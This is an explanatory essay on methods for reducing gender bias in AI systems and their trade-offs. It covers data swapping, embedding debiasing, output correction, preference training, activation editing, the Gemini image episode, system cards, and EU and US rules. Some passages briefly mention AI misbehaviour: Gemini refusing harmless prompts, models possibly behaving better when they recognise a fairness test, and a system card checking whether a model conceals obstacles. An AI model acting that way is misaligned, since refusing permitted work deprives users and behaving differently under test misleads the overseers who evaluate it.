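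Later models can also learn a correction from the data, including one that goes too far. If each model in the surveyor example added five points instead of removing them, women's share would be 45%, 50% and then 55%. Something like this may already be happening, since women make up a larger share of the characters in many current chatbots' stories than of the workforce, and some of those stories presumably end up in later training data. That could help explain why the Olmo 3 base model favoured women before any post-training, though the researchers who found this did not test the explanation. Later models would also learn from such stories which occupations have relatively more women, since nurses in them are still more often female than carpenters.

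When models train on earlier models' output, developers could choose the examples to reduce unfairness. Wyllie and colleagues simulated this by selecting each model's training examples to represent every combination of group and label as equally as possible. This reduced unfairness in most of their tests. It did not help with a collection of faces from seven racial groups, because the first generator had produced too few faces from most of the groups for the method to select.

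## What reduces gender bias in these systems, and at what cost?

The earliest way to reduce bias is to choose training examples more evenly, which helped in most of Wyllie and colleagues' tests. Developers can also change how a model represents words, correct its answers, retrain its character or redesign its persona. Late corrections tend to take less work because they don't change the finished model, but the model then keeps whatever bias it has learned.

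### Balancing and swapping the data

One way to balance a collection is to remove or repeat examples until each activity has as many women as men. If 90 of 100 pictures of mechanics show men, removing 80 of the men leaves only 20 pictures. Using each picture of a woman nine times keeps every picture, but the model may memorise the ten women instead of learning to recognise female mechanics.

For text, a program can supply the missing training examples by copying each sentence and swapping the gendered words. It adds "the surgeon washed her hands" to match "the surgeon washed his hands", so "surgeon" appears equally often with either pronoun. Researchers tried this in 2018, when they introduced WinoBias, a test of how software decides whom a pronoun refers to. Programs had scored about 21 points higher on average when the right answer fitted a stereotype than when it contradicted one. Training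 on the swapped text, combined with altered word vectors, removed the gap on WinoBias with little effect on scores on ordinary tests.

Swapping gendered words doubles the training text, which adds a lot of computation when a model learns from trillions of tokens. It also creates false sentences, such as ones about female popes, and misses other clues to gender. Tokas and colleagues found that a model trained on pictures with equal numbers of men and women still guessed gender from skis. A smaller change can work when developers know where the bias comes in. Kumar and colleagues largely removed a reward model's preference for women by randomly adding "I am a woman" or "I am a man" to its training examples.

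*How AI reinforces gender bias and what we can do about it* (2025), from the United Nations gender equality agency UN Women, advises developers to select data that represent all genders and to remove historical links between jobs and one gender. These aims can conflict. An accurate archive of twentieth-century surgery will mostly mention men, and a model trained on data without that link could not explain why there were so few female surgeons.

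### Removing a gender direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues, who found the "homemaker" analogy, also proposed a way to repair word embeddings. Subtracting the vector for "she" from the vector for "he" gives a direction, g, that runs from female to male. After scaling g to length 1, a program measures how far each word's vector, w, points that way and subtracts that part:

bias(w) = w · g

new w = w − bias(w) × g

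In a simplified embedding, each word might have only two numbers, the first for gender and the second for everything else it has in common with office and care work:

| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (−0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0.8) |
| receptionist | (−0.5, 0.7) | (0, 0.7) |
| captain | (0.6, −0.7) | (0, −0.7) |

"Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he". But it is still close to "receptionist" and far from "captain", so a program given the gender association of one of these words could predict the others.

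Gonen and Goldberg showed in *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019) that this happens in real embeddings. They tested the method above and a second one, which trains a new embedding that puts most gender information in the last number of each vector, where a developer can delete it. First they had a program sort the 1,000 most gendered words into two groups by similarity alone. Then they trained a classifier on 1,000 words from a larger list and had it predict the original gender association of 4,000 others.

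| Accuracy (guessing gives 50%) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting, gender direction removed | 99.9% | 92.5% |
| Sorting, last number deleted | 100% | 85.6% |
| Predicting, gender direction removed | 98.25% | 88.88% |
| Predicting, last number deleted | 98.65% | 96.53% |

Men's and women's names also kept their different associations with career and family words. The debiasing methods had barely lowered scores on standard tests of word similarity, and Gonen and Goldberg suggest this was because most pairs of words stayed as similar to each other as before.

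The percentages overstate the problem for ordinary vocabulary, because they come from the most gendered words in the embedding. Some of these, such as "breastfeeding" and "bra", are associated with women for reasons other than stereotype. The experiment shows that a hiring program could use the remaining information, but it didn't test whether one would. Amazon's CV software, however, had learned to use substitutes for gender without being programmed to.

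### Correcting the totals

Zhao and colleagues left their photograph model unchanged and adjusted its answers. Their algorithm requires the share of men in the answers for each activity to stay within five percentage points of the share in the training data. Men were 33% of the training examples for cooking, so the lowest acceptable share is 28%.

Checking this requires a whole batch of answers, since one picture has no gender ratio. But searching through every combination of labels for thousands of pictures would take far too long. The researchers therefore used a method called Lagrangian relaxation, which turns each limit into an adjustable penalty:

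1. The model labels every picture separately, choosing the answer with the highest score. Suppose it labels 16 of 100 cooks as men.
2. The program measures how far the total misses the limit. The minimum is 28, so the shortfall is 12.
3. It multiplies the shortfall by a step size, 0.1 in the experiments, and adds the result to the penalty, which starts at zero. The penalty is now 1.2.
4. The model labels the pictures again, with the penalty reducing the lead of "woman" over "man" in every picture of cooking. Scores are logarithms of probabilities, so "woman" now wins only where it was originally more than e^1.2, or about 3.3, times as likely as "man". A cook who was 70% likely to be a woman becomes a man, while one who was 90% likely remains a woman.
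5. If men now exceed the minimum, the penalty shrinks, though never below zero. If they are still too few, it grows. The program repeats the process until the batch meets every limit or it has completed 100 rounds.

On new pictures, the algorithm cut mean amplification by 40.5% for activities and 47.5% for objects, with almost no loss of accuracy:

| | Activities (imSitu) | Objects (COCO) |
|---|---|---|
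| Mean amplification | 0.042 → 0.025 | 0.040 → 0.021 |
| Accuracy | 24.14% → 24.01% | 45.40% → 45.38% |
| Number outside the limits | 149 → 102 | 38 → 16 |

Nearly half of the 212 activities still fell outside their limits. Men's share of cooks, for instance, rose from 16% to only 20%. The algorithm worked least well for activities with little initial bias, probably because the same penalty applies to every picture of an activity.

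The algorithm also makes errors that average accuracy hides. It corrects a total by changing individual labels, but it can't determine which of the uncertain cooks are men, so it will label some women as men. These errors may be acceptable in statistics about a photo library, but they are harder to defend if each label affects a person. Using the training data as the target also preserves any imbalance already in it.

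### Retraining, instructing and editing a chatbot

A chatbot answers one request at a time and in open-ended text, so developers usually try to change its habits instead of its totals. Preference training offers one way, with less biased answers as the chosen examples. Cheng, Zan and colleagues (2025), in *Detection, Classification, and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, used direct preference optimisation to teach a Qwen 2.5 model with seven billion parameters to rewrite biased Chinese sentences. The chosen answers were rewrites by people. GPT-4 supplied the rejected ones, which kept the bias, distorted the meaning or did both. Training then minimised

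loss = −log σ(β × [log(p_c / q_c) − log(p_r / q_r)])

Here p_c and p_r are the probabilities the model now gives the chosen and rejected answers, q_c and q_r are the probabilities it gave them before training, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the chosen answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. The setting β controls how far the model may move from its original state.

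The small model's score rose from 0.218 without training to 0.248 after example answers and 0.286 after preference training. GPT-4o scored 0.259 without this training. Preference pairs from an earlier project raised the small model's score to only 0.223, so the examples apparently have to suit the task.

These numbers are BLEU scores, which count how many words and phrases a rewrite shares with a person's version, so they don't measure bias. If the person changed "A nurse should care for her patients" to "their patients", a program that left the sentence unchanged would still match six of the seven words. Cheng and colleagues made a better case for their system as a detector. With step-by-step reasoning, its score for finding biased sentences rose from 0.69 to 0.87, where 1 is perfect.

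*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, OpenAI's paper on ChatGPT users' names, reports that post-training, including reinforcement learning, significantly reduced harmful stereotypes in replies. However, its measure would not have detected a gap in average salary advice. The surplus of women in chatbots' stories also suggests that post-training can have side effects.

Instructions are much easier to apply, since an operator can add or remove a line like "do not consider gender" in a system prompt in a minute. But Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that such instructions worked in simple hiring tests and failed in more realistic ones. When the prompt included details such as a description of the company's culture or a limit on how many candidates to accept, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups. The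 models favoured women over men and Black candidates over White ones.

Karvonen and Marks then edited the models' internal numbers, a method similar to the repair of word embeddings. They found directions in these numbers that correlated with race and gender. While the model was answering, they moved its representation of every candidate to a neutral position along those directions. The differences fell below 2.5% in every case, usually below 1%, and the models lost little general ability.

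This is the most promising of the chatbot results for hiring, although an employer who rents a model through a website can't edit its internal numbers. Gonen and Goldberg's warning also applies here, because neutralising one direction may not remove every clue to gender. A model that could not represent gender would also give poor advice in some conversations, such as those about pregnancy or sexual harassment.

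### Gemini's popes and the choice of target

In February 2024, users who asked Google's Gemini for historical pictures received images of women as popes and of Black and Asian people as German soldiers in the Second World War. Within weeks of launching the feature, Google stopped the chatbot from generating images of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice-president, explained that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also begun refusing some harmless prompts. Images of people returned that August, at first for paying subscribers.

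Most of the anger was about race, but the error applies equally to gender. Google was trying to fix a real problem, since image generators tend to draw engineers as men and nurses as women without correction. Its fix replaced one assumption with another and applied it to every request.

Efforts to reduce gender bias can aim for at least three competing targets. The two familiar ones are equal shares of men and women, and real-world proportions, which for popes means only men. The third is to make no assumption about gender, for example by writing "they" about a doctor whose gender the user has not mentioned. This is seldom possible in a picture of a doctor, because viewers will probably see a man or a woman.

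When people ask for advice, the goal is usually to give everybody the same answer. A woman who asks what salary to request should get the figure a man would get. Medicine is an exception. In UN Women's *Artificial intelligence and gender equality*, Natacha Sangwa, a student from Rwanda, says that women often get inaccurate diagnoses from AI because it does not recognise how their symptoms can differ from men's. Ignoring the patient's gender would make the problem worse.

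A general chatbot receives all of these requests, so no single ratio can be right for it. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) therefore recommends disclosure and testing instead of outcomes set in advance, such as a rule that one group's selection rate must be at least 80% of another's. Developers would disclose how they built a system and test it under different designs and inputs, so that others can judge it in context. This is sensible for a model with thousands of uses, but an employer who buys hiring software still has to choose a target, and the approach helps only if companies publish what they find.

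### Changing the persona

Researchers have tested parts of the remedies for stereotyped personas, but they mostly have not measured whether anyone's view of women changed.

| Remedy | What researchers have measured | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| No stated gender | People cooperated with such AI partners more than with male-labelled ones and less than with female-labelled ones (Bazazi and colleagues) | Whether it changes how users treat women |
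| A choice of voice at set-up | How far people perceive and prefer different voices | Whether it weakens stereotypes |
| Firm replies to abuse | How assistants' wording changed between 2017 and 2020 (Brookings) | Whether users become less abusive |
| More varied teams | Individual programmers' bias and how far their errors overlap (Cowgill and colleagues) | Whether a chatbot's character changes |

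A genderless voice such as Q keeps a company from presenting its helper as a woman, but users can still assign it a gender, as they did with Kip's penguin. Asking users to choose a gender adds one screen to set-up. If most of them pick a woman for an assistant and a man for an adviser, the stereotype persists, even though the company didn't make the choice.

A good reason to use firm replies, even if they don't reduce abuse, is that they make the character a less demeaning portrayal of a woman. The risk is that the system will use them by mistake, for example on someone who quotes an insult they received and asks how to respond.

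UN Women also wants change among developers. According to Open Magazine's *AI Isn’t Neutral* (2026), the agency expects developers from varied backgrounds to notice more bias during design. UN Women's *AI is already rewriting reality for billions of people*, published before UN talks on AI governance in July 2026, calls for women's rights and experience to be included at every stage, from development to governance. It notes that only 24 of 138 countries mention gender in a national AI strategy, and that 18 of those include substantive measures.

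That recommendation is not based on a test, and the available evidence supports only part of it. Women in Cowgill's experiment wrote programs as biased as men's, but they made different mistakes, and women in the research on product design imagined a female user more readily than men did. A mixed team might therefore be more likely to notice, for example, that a health watch was designed only for male users, even if its individual members were no less prejudiced. Fair access to well-paid work is also a reason to hire more women, even if doing so has no effect on chatbots.

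UN Women also makes a commercial case, reporting that brands with advertising free of gender stereotypes had 3.46% higher short-term sales and 16.26% higher long-term sales. Those figures aren't specific to AI-generated advertisements, and successful brands may have more money for careful campaigns. The more practical statistic is that only 51% of marketers have a person check AI-generated material before release. Such a check would catch an obviously stereotyped picture, but not a skew across a thousand pictures that each look acceptable.

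### What the laboratories publish

Companies describe their tests in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The first nine chapters of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) cover harmful requests, attacks, health, hallucinations, alignment and monitoring, but none has a section on bias or fairness. The closest test to one for bias concerns teenagers, and OpenAI reports large gains in how the model handles eating disorders with them. A single score can improve even if the chatbot still warns girls about these illnesses but not boys, a difference Plan International found.

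OpenAI's main published test of gender bias is still its 2024 study, which varied users' names across 66 tasks and six models. In *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT*, OpenAI acknowledges that the study dealt mainly with English text, two genders and common American names, and that clues other than names probably matter. Later research on writing style supports the point about other clues.

Anthropic has kept a bias section in its system cards for Claude, and a recent card lists three tests, covering political even-handedness, election integrity and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. Only the benchmark directly includes gender, as one of nine categories. A typical question deliberately leaves out the information needed to answer it. For example, a man and a woman leave a meeting, and the model has to say which of them is the secretary. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A second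 version adds the missing fact to check whether the model uses it even when it contradicts the stereotype.

Claude Mythos Preview answered all the ambiguous questions correctly, with a bias score close to zero. This is a good result, but a test on which a model gets full marks can no longer distinguish it from a better one. The benchmark's questions also have obvious correct answers. It doesn't measure whether a model suggests lower salaries to women or blames men more in quarrels, where each reply looks reasonable on its own. Models may also behave better when they recognise a fairness test.

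Evidence on the newest models is thinner. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) has sections on biological, cyber and self-improvement risks and on whether the model conceals obstacles to its work. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), a review of Anthropic's latest card, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz lists a chapter on safeguards and harmlessness, the chapter that contained the bias tests in the earlier card. These documents do not show whether GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Google's Gemini 4 was tested specifically for gender bias before release.

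Companies have disclosed more about political bias than about gender bias. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes how the company trains and evaluates for bias in terms of political even-handedness. Fortune (2025) reports that in Anthropic's comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. OpenAI also told Fox News that political bias had fallen in its GPT-5 models. Scores for political even-handedness can't replace a test for gender bias, because a chatbot could present both sides of an abortion debate fairly and still assume that every engineer is a man.

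Fortune links the focus on political bias to new US procurement rules and the business risk of a public dispute over bias. No buyer comparable to the US government has demanded figures on gender bias.

### Rules in Europe and the United States

The EU AI Act places its strictest duties on systems with "high-risk" uses, which include filtering job applications, evaluating candidates and targeting job advertisements. Article 10 requires developers of these systems to use relevant and sufficiently representative data, look for biases likely to cause illegal discrimination, and take appropriate measures against them. Article 15 also requires them to limit biased feedback loops in systems that keep learning after release.

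These duties were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay of up to 16 months for uses such as hiring, on the grounds that the technical standards companies need were late. The original Act also lets developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, under strict safeguards, when they can't detect or correct bias without it. The Commission proposed extending this permission to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them.

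European data-protection law classes race, health and sexual orientation as sensitive, but not a person's sex, so the permission matters less for simple comparisons of men and women. A company needs it mainly to find out whether its software treats Black women differently from White women, or to study bias against transgender people when the data reveal something about their health.

Supporters can point out that the Act makes developers look for bias before someone loses a job, whereas a discrimination case usually comes afterwards. It also covers the decisions with the clearest allocative harm. Critics reasonably object that "appropriate measures" is vague, that documentation is expensive for small companies, and that representative data don't guarantee unbiased output, as the photographs of cooks showed. An ordinary chatbot that gives a woman worse salary advice is generally not high-risk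 under the Act. Older law can fill some gaps. The Dutch and French findings against Meta's job advertising relied on equality rules, not the AI Act.

American federal policy reflects the opposite concern, that attempts to correct bias distort the truth. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires language models bought by federal agencies to be truthful, including about history and science, and ideologically neutral. The order calls diversity, equity and inclusion an ideology that threatens reliable AI, and cites generated pictures that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders.

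Gemini's pictures are the best argument for the order, because a government archive or school programme should not produce pictures of female medieval popes. The order also allows companies to show neutrality by disclosing their system prompts, specifications or evaluations, and outsiders could use these to check for gender bias. If applied evenly, its neutrality requirement would cover a model that blames men more than women for the same act, a bias that current audits have found.

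The main difficulty is the order's definition of neutrality. The order counts the manipulation of racial or sexual representation in outputs as part of the ideology it opposes. Swapping pronouns in training data or asking a generator for equal numbers of male and female engineers could fit that description, but leaving a model to exaggerate men's share of male-dominated jobs would not. A cautious supplier might decide it is safest not to correct such a model. The order applies only to federal purchases, but a company that sells the same model to everyone has little reason to maintain a second version.
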